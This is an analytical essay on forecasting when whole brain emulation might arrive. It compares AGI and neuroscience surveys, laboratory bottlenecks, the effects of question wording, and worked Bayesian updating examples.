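Forecasts for AGI also differ by decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expected it within one to four years as of early 2026. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

Metaculus forecasts are much closer to those of the laboratory leaders. In 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

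Much of the spread comes from definitions. The researchers who gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task also gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Opinion also changes quickly. Those medians were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey taken the year before.

How much advanced AI changes the date of WBE depends on whether it can speed up laboratory work. An AI could match human experts at everything they do on a computer while people still sliced and stained all the brain tissue by hand. A forecaster who expects WBE ten years after "AGI" should therefore say whether "AGI" means AI that can do a scientist's computer work or AI that can also run a laboratory without people.

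### How soon WBE could follow

The memo offers the most detailed estimate of the delay. djbinder, who used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, imagines that superintelligent AI has made data analysis and experimental design almost free. These laboratory steps would still take time:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
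| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. djbinder concludes that WBE might follow AGI by several years, but probably not by several months.

The 7 months is close to a physical minimum, and reaching it would take an enormous amount of equipment. By djbinder's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast light microscopes, and scanning it in two months would take about 96,000. Nobody currently makes them in such numbers, so someone would have to build them in advance or during the earlier steps.

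The time allowed for the mouse step looks too short for an emulation that has to last. A year might be enough for an emulation that behaves normally for an afternoon, but probably not to show that one would stay sane for a decade. To test whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze as well after six months as a real one does, researchers need a real mouse that learned the maze six months earlier. They could start training mice early, but every failed attempt to correct slow changes in the model could add months. djbinder also regards the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the main uncertainty, and thinks that getting them slightly wrong might alter a person's learning, emotions and personality as long-term drug use does.

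The delay also depends on which AI milestone it is measured from. The memo's heading refers to AGI, but its argument depends on superintelligence. On Metaculus, the median estimate is 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence, with an interquartile range of 8 months to almost 10 years. Adding 28 months to djbinder's total puts WBE about three to four years after weakly general AI, even if the laboratory work goes well.

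Schons also thinks biology will set the pace, but he expects it to slow the work much more. He describes a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes", in which chemistry and physics determine how long many steps take. The process also relies on skills that take people years of lab work to learn.

Speeding up only some of the steps may not help much. Suppose human WBE needs 30 more years of work, 20 for analysis and programming and 10 for experiments that have to happen one after another. Even if AI reduced the 20 years to nothing, the experiments would still take 10 years, so the project would go only three times as fast.

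djbinder quotes Schons's argument and says "I basically agree", yet ends up with a possible delay of about a year. The two are partly answering different questions, since Schons is writing about AI progress in general and the memo assumes superintelligence and very large budgets. They also seem to differ about how many slow steps must happen in sequence. The memo has three. If there are really two dozen, and each takes three months, the work would last six years without a single failure. No one has yet produced a validated emulation of any animal, so nobody has a tested list of the steps, and the longer list seems the safer guess.

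The case for a larger speed-up starts from AI's general effect on science. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and he applies the same estimate to neuroscience. He thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably keep it outside that window. General caution about AI doesn't explain this view, since he also predicts cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan.

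Metaculus forecasters made a similar distinction in November 2025. They gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, compared with the 1% for mind uploading on will_aldred's question.

Some people think Amodei's timetable is too slow. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that Amodei imagines AI as something like top human experts running perhaps 100 times faster. The commenter sees no reason for progress to stop there. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Neither prediction is specifically about emulation, but an AI far more capable than any human scientist might find a way to scan brains that avoids most of the slow steps.

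djbinder doubts it. Any method would have to extract petabytes of detail, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Light scatters too much to image deep inside a living brain, and MRI signals are too weak at that scale. These limits make it unlikely that anyone will scan a living person's brain in such detail. They say less about dead tissue, where the obstacle is throughput, and djbinder admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

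The size of the speed-up also affects how much the older disagreements matter. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2035 and immediately makes all the remaining work go faster by the same factor, so that AI speeds up the slow experiments as well. The table applies this to three dates, treated as if they were forecasts for a world without AGI:

| Date without AGI | Work goes twice as fast | Work goes ten times as fast |
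|---|---|---|
| 2049 (near Schons's optimistic estimate) | 2042 | 2036 |
| 2064 (the median in Sandberg's model, if WBE arrives) | 2050 | 2038 |
| 2125 (the surveyed neuroscientists' median) | 2080 | 2044 |

Without AGI, the earliest and latest dates are 76 years apart. With a tenfold speed-up, the gap shrinks to 8 years, and the date depends mostly on when AGI arrives. With a twofold speed-up, the gap is still 38 years, so the old arguments about synapses and molecules remain important. Judging by Schons's argument, the speed-up would probably be closer to twofold than tenfold, at least for AI that cannot run a laboratory.

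### Would anyone still build one, or be allowed to?

All of this assumes that someone with enough money still wants a human emulation after AGI arrives. Employers probably wouldn't, because a purpose-built AI would do the same work for far less. djbinder estimates that an emulation would cost at least $20,000 an hour to run and could think at up to about five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost at least $4,000. Chips will get cheaper, but that would make AI cheaper too.

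Concern about AI risk motivates some supporters of WBE, but that motive could largely disappear before emulation arrives. They have hoped to copy trusted people, or run them faster, to help make advanced AI safe. David Dalrymple, whose worm project failed a decade earlier, presented a plan for a crash programme at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue with Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart, examined the plan because the dialogue's organiser thought it "huge if true". To help, such a programme has to finish before the most dangerous period is over. Schons says the speed of AI development has made him less certain that emulation would help. djbinder thinks investing in WBE before AGI is probably not a cost-effective way to reduce the risk.

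Funders who expect AGI soon and accept that reasoning may put their money elsewhere, which would delay WBE if AGI arrives late or never.

Other motives could remain after AGI arrives. Researchers would still want a brain they can experiment on without harming a patient, though less urgently if AI could cure diseases by other means. Some people would still want to be uploaded to live longer. Demand could be large, but if treatments for ageing arrive first, as the Metaculus forecasts suggest, many might prefer to keep their bodies and wait.

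Governments might forbid emulation in any case. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey mentioned both regulation and a deliberate ethical decision as possible barriers to creating digital minds. They were divided on whether a moratorium until 2040 would be good or bad, but leaned slightly towards good. They also considered brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of consciousness, so lawmakers who wanted to ban conscious computers would have good reason to include human emulations. A moratorium on AGI alone could instead give WBE time to arrive first, but researchers would have to develop it without AGI's help.

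Participants most often cited a catastrophe that prevents anyone from creating digital minds as a barrier. Advanced AI could cause one, so its arrival might raise both the chance of WBE within a few years and the chance that WBE never happens. The 2026 Metaculus forecast gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, which would barely lower a WBE forecast, but someone who thinks the risk is 30% would need to lower theirs much more.

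The decision might not be up to people. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought AI systems in control of the future might create digital minds out of curiosity, while others thought a superintelligence might see no reason to.

### Combining the possibilities

A forecaster can handle all this by making separate estimates for a future with AGI and a future without it, then weighting each by its probability. Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does, she thinks WBE has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, after allowing for laboratory delays, bans, catastrophes and lack of interest. If it doesn't, she gives WBE a 10% chance. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) Her overall chance of WBE by 2060 is

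0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%.

Now suppose she reads *AI 2027* and becomes convinced that AGI would solve almost any technical problem within ten years. She raises the 50% to 90%, and the total becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. Her median year moves from after 2060 to before it, although she has learned nothing new about brains. Any estimate above about 77% for the AGI case would bring the total above 50%.

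Changing the other inputs has less effect in this example:

| Change to the original estimates | Chance of WBE by 2060 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| WBE by 2060 without AGI by 2050: 30% instead of 10% | 42% |
| AGI by 2050: 90% instead of 60% | 46% |
| WBE by 2060 with AGI by 2050: 90% instead of 50% | 58% |

A breakthrough in brain mapping that tripled the chance of WBE without AGI would add only eight percentage points to her overall estimate, because she thinks AGI is more likely than not. The same breakthrough would add much more for someone who considered AGI unlikely.

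"AGI by 2050" also covers a wide range of arrival dates. If AGI arrives in 2028, that leaves 32 years for it to help produce an emulation by 2060, but if it arrives in 2049, that leaves only 11. Someone who expects AGI before 2030 should therefore use a higher figure than 50%, unless she thinks the obstacles after AGI are mostly legal or that nobody will want an emulation. A more careful calculation would use a separate estimate for each decade in which AGI might arrive.

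Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters of AGI answer conditional questions, so that decision-makers can see what the forecasts depend on. The same advice would help with WBE, because forecasters who disagree sharply can give the same total. A second forecaster might think AGI is 10% likely by 2050, and give WBE a 70% chance by 2060 with it and 30% without it. His total is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, which is also 34%. If AGI arrived in 2030, he would raise his forecast to at least 70%, while hers would rise only to about 50%.

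## How much weight should each forecast get?

Nobody can weigh two dates against each other without knowing what event each forecaster had in mind and what they took for granted. The main forecasts for human WBE differ on both:

| Forecast | Who made it | What counts as arrival | What it assumes | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons (2026) | One specialist | A convincing generic emulation | Someone emulates a fly or fish first | None; the optimistic date is the late 2040s | Late 2040s to late 2090s |
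| Sandberg (2014) | One researcher's model | An emulation that a project with $1 million to $1 billion can afford | WBE arrives at some point | 2064 | 2053–2080 (middle half) |
| Metaculus (2025) | 173 self-selected forecasters | A brain "successfully emulated in full" | Nothing stated | 2073 | 2042–2207 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024 survey) | About 230 neuroscientists | One emulation indistinguishable from the brain it copies | Nothing stated | 2125 | 2075–2200 (10% to 90%) |
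| djbinder (2026) | A forum memo written partly with AI | A working emulation | Superintelligent AI and very large budgets | None | Probably several years after AGI |

The average of the four calendar years (2078, counting the late 2040s as 2049) is useless because it mixes a best case with three medians, and generic emulations with person-specific ones.

### How much of the gap is real?

The earliest and latest of these dates are 76 years apart, partly because they are different kinds of number. Schons's late 2040s is his best case, and he allows 20 to 50 extra years, so 2069 is well within what he expects. Because of the answer options in the neuroscientists' survey, "2125" could mean a date as early as about 2110. Using 2069 and 2110 instead reduces the gap to 41 years.

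The rest of the disagreement could come from the difference between a generic emulation and a person-specific one. Nobody has asked the same people to date both, so we don't know how far apart they would put them. A gap of 20 years would leave about 20 years of disagreement unexplained, and a gap of 40 would leave almost none.

The dates for smaller animals are a better test because the definitions matter less. Worms, for example, have few individual memories to preserve. Schons expects a fly or fish emulation by 2034, while the median neuroscientist gave a worm only a 10% chance by 2035. Advanced AI has little time to change the outcome before then. Schons does think worms are unusually hard to record from, but his dates for a mouse are also earlier. The latest is the late 2040s, more than 15 years before the neuroscientists' median of 2065.

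A reasonable guess is that definitions, rounding and the use of a best case explain at least half of the 76-year gap, and that optimists and typical neuroscientists truly differ by 20 or 30 years. Sarma and colleagues similarly concluded that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

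### What wording does to a date

Wording alone can move a forecast date by 70 years. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys ask AI researchers about two milestones. One is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to be able to do every task by some year should expect them to be able to do every job by then too.

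In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, calls the difference surprising. The 774 people who answered the occupations question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. The gap also appeared in 2016, when researchers gave 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

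AI researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether the question said "every task" or "every occupation", and that gap is about as large as the one between Schons's forecast and the neuroscientists'. A generic emulation differs from a person-specific one much more than those two wordings differ from each other.

A more recent case involved the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Panelists read three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would later agree that each one had happened. The institute first reported these estimates as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, and revised its report after readers objected (according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*). The expected share of votes for a scenario can differ greatly from its probability. For example, someone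 who is certain that 70% of the panel will choose the middle scenario would answer "70%", but thinks that scenario is practically guaranteed to win the vote.

A forecast's date also depends on the conditions in the question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' median year for AGI is 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the median moves to about 2057, based on the same kind of interpolation that moved Sandberg's date from 2064 to 2072.

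### Naming the year or naming the probability

Surveys usually ask when something will happen in one of two ways. A fixed-year question gives a year and asks for a probability, while a fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes the wording of both from a 2019 survey. Some researchers estimated how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10% and other set levels.

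People's answers vary with the framing of the question, whereas a perfectly consistent person's answers would lie on the same curve either way. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes of framing can shift AGI estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts deals with this by giving each version to half of its respondents and combining the results.

The neuroscientists answered only fixed-probability questions, which push doubters to name some year. A fixed-year question would let a doubter answer "3% by 2100" instead. Nobody has tried fixed-year questions, so the 2125 forecast could easily be off by a decade or more for this reason alone. Anyone who repeats the survey could check this with little extra effort by asking half the sample for the chance of WBE by 2075, 2125 and 2200.

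Whether a survey reports the median or the mean also matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* was a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few gave very late ones. Such answers would affect the mean even more in a WBE survey, because more people expect a very long wait for WBE than for human-level AI.

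A range avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, instead of quoting a median. Even that range doesn't show how much individuals differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people.

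Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among staff of the AI company Anthropic, 91% expected it, compared with 39% of US adults. WBE enthusiasts and clinical neurologists might differ just as much.

### How well do experts forecast technology?

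Expertise in a subject is a poor guide to forecasting skill. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock later scored thousands of expert predictions and found the average expert did little better than simple rules, such as assuming nothing would change.

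Some people forecast well. Most "superforecasters" earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, and researchers later found that they stayed accurate for several years. But they answered questions that resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes.

Superforecasters' skill did not carry over well to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

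The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

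Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Other medians were fairly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

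These results cover a year or two, the range where forecasters have the most information. The AI researchers' 30-year forecast about mathematics is more like the WBE forecasts, and it seems to have been about 28 years too late. It shows that a large sample of specialists can be badly wrong about their own field, though one example isn't enough to establish a typical error.

### Does the surprise about AI apply to laboratory biology?

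If specialists underestimated AI, neuroscientists may be underestimating brain emulation too. This argument has some merit, because estimates for mapping a mouse brain fell from 17 years to five within three years, partly because of AI tracing software. A forecaster who extrapolated the older, slower trend in mapping costs would have missed this, much as AI forecasters missed the faster trend that began in 2024.

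The timing of the neuroscientists' survey also suggests that 2125 is too late. They answered a few months before AI researchers forecast a major mathematical result for 2054. The people building AI didn't foresee how fast it would progress, so the neuroscientists probably didn't either.

But the forecasts that failed were mostly about work done entirely inside a computer, where an AI can try again in seconds. Forecasts about slower changes held up. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Much of the laboratory work needed for an emulation is also slow.

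In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up to use ChatGPT, and the study came from OpenAI, which sells it. Liao and colleagues also warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

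Past forecasts of brain emulation have also erred in the opposite direction, with Dalrymple's worm and Markram's human brain both failing to arrive on time. Todd's examples are also less independent than they look. He explains that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and that progress stayed on the faster one. If most forecasters made the same mistake, their misses amount to roughly one surprise about the speed of AI, and don't show that experts underestimate technology in general.

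Forecasters should expect tracing, image analysis and model fitting to go faster than most people assumed in 2024, but they have no comparable reason to shorten their estimates for growing, recording, preserving and staining tissue.

### How the evidence compares with that for AI

Forecasts of advanced AI have much more behind them:

| | Human WBE | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expert survey with a date | About 230 neuroscientists | 2,778 AI researchers |
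| Number of times run | Once | Four (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) |
| Same people asked again | No | 264 experts and superforecasters, after nine months |
| Measured progress | Cost and size of brain maps, with a few new results a decade | Test scores and task lengths, with new results every few weeks |
| Forecasts that have come due | A handful, mostly about small brains | Many, mostly about test scores |

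The most recent survey in the series, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is nearly seven times the size of the neuroscientists' survey. But a larger sample reduces only random error. The 2023 survey was the largest of all, and its two wordings still produced dates about 70 years apart.

Repeated surveys are more valuable, especially when the same people answer. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change only because different people took part. If a survey of different neuroscientists gave 2095 next year, nobody could tell whether opinion had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by surveying the same panel again. When it asked participants again to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. The experts'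 average rose by only 0.2 points, and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

AI forecasters can also update on measurements. The evaluator METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, relied heavily on that trend when Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. These forecasts could still be wrong, but their dates are close enough that forecasters will soon be able to check them.

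Nobody who forecasts human WBE gets the kind of feedback Todd got. His forecasts kept coming due, so he noticed two mistakes in his method within a year, and his later forecasts were better. A neuroscientist who said 2125 will never learn whether she was right. Even the trend in mapping costs rests on very few completed projects. Schons counts ten worms and two fruit flies whose wiring has been fully reconstructed since 1986.

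A forecast range for WBE should be wider than one for AGI. AI researchers had larger surveys, better measurements and quicker feedback, and their forecasts about mathematics still seem to have been off by decades.

### Using the dates

A forecaster who wants the chance of a generic human emulation by the end of 2070 should first check which forecasts are about that event. Schons's forecast is, and Sandberg's roughly is. The neuroscientists gave dates for something harder, so their 10% chance by 2075 is a minimum for her estimate, assuming they answered consistently.

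Next she should state what she assumes about AI. If she assumes that it keeps getting better at software while people still run the laboratories, the Metaculus median deserves little weight, because nearly all of the crowd's early dates seem to come from scenarios with AGI. If she instead expects AGI by 2035, the crowd's forecast and djbinder's memo are more relevant than the neuroscientists' survey.

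Then she should widen the ranges. There is no exact rule, but a crude one is to treat a stated 10–90% range as if it were 20–80%. Only three of Todd's five formal forecasts landed inside his intervals, and he is better at this than most. For the neuroscientists, this would mean a 20% chance by 2075 and a 20% chance of arrival after 2200 or never. The late end may need to be even later because, as Alstott argues, most forecasts leave out some of the technologies WBE requires.

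Sandberg's model gives about 47% by 2070 across all runs. The median neuroscientist gave emulation from a complete map and recordings a 62% chance, and multiplying by that lowers the figure to about 30%. The adjusted survey gives somewhat more than 20%, since her event is easier. Schons's range would allow a higher figure, but only if someone emulates a small brain first. She settles on 30%.

Schons's essay gets the most weight on costs and on the earliest plausible date, because he researched each step and gives his reasons. The neuroscientists get more weight on whether emulation might fail altogether, since they have little to gain from optimism. Sandberg's model is most useful as a framework for newer estimates.

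### Updating on a fly or a fish

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios and to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider. For WBE, the best near-term event to watch for is a validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish by the end of 2034, the last year of Schons's range.

Forecasters should write down now what would count as a whole brain emulation. A reasonable standard, which Eon's 2026 simulated fly would not meet, has two requirements. An independent team must test the model against living animals in experiments its builders had not seen, and the real wiring must predict the results much better than shuffled wiring does.

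She also needs two more estimates. If a human emulation is going to arrive by 2070, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the small one arrives by 2034. If it isn't, she thinks the chance is 20%, because a fly could turn out to be feasible while human brains remain out of reach. Her overall chance of seeing the milestone is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32%.

If it happens, her chance of a human emulation by 2070 becomes 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or 56%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, or 18%. Success would change her forecast more than failure would, because she thought failure was more likely.

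Here are the results for her and for two others who start elsewhere (all the inputs are illustrative):

| | Optimist | Middle | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation by 2070, judged today | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Small emulation by 2034, if the human one will arrive by 2070 | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Small emulation by 2034, if it won't | 65% | 20% | 5% |
| Small emulation by 2034, overall | 80% | 32% | 7% |
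| Human emulation by 2070, after success | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| Human emulation by 2070, after failure | 30% | 18% | 8% |

Failure to reach the milestone would halve the optimist's estimate, but success would barely change it. The sceptic's estimate would rise sharply after a success and barely change after a failure. They are 50 percentage points apart today and would be about 32 apart after a success or 22 after a failure, so either result would bring their estimates closer.

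How the team succeeds should affect her estimate almost as much as whether it succeeds. In the middle column, success is three times as likely if human emulation is on the way as if it isn't. But if the team succeeds by recording nearly every neuron in the fish, which nobody can do in a human, that success might be almost as likely if human emulation stays out of reach. A ratio of 1.5 would then be fairer, and her estimate would rise only to 39%. If the team instead predicts what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, it will have solved the problem that human emulation depends on. A ratio of 5 would then be reasonable, and her estimate would rise to 68%.
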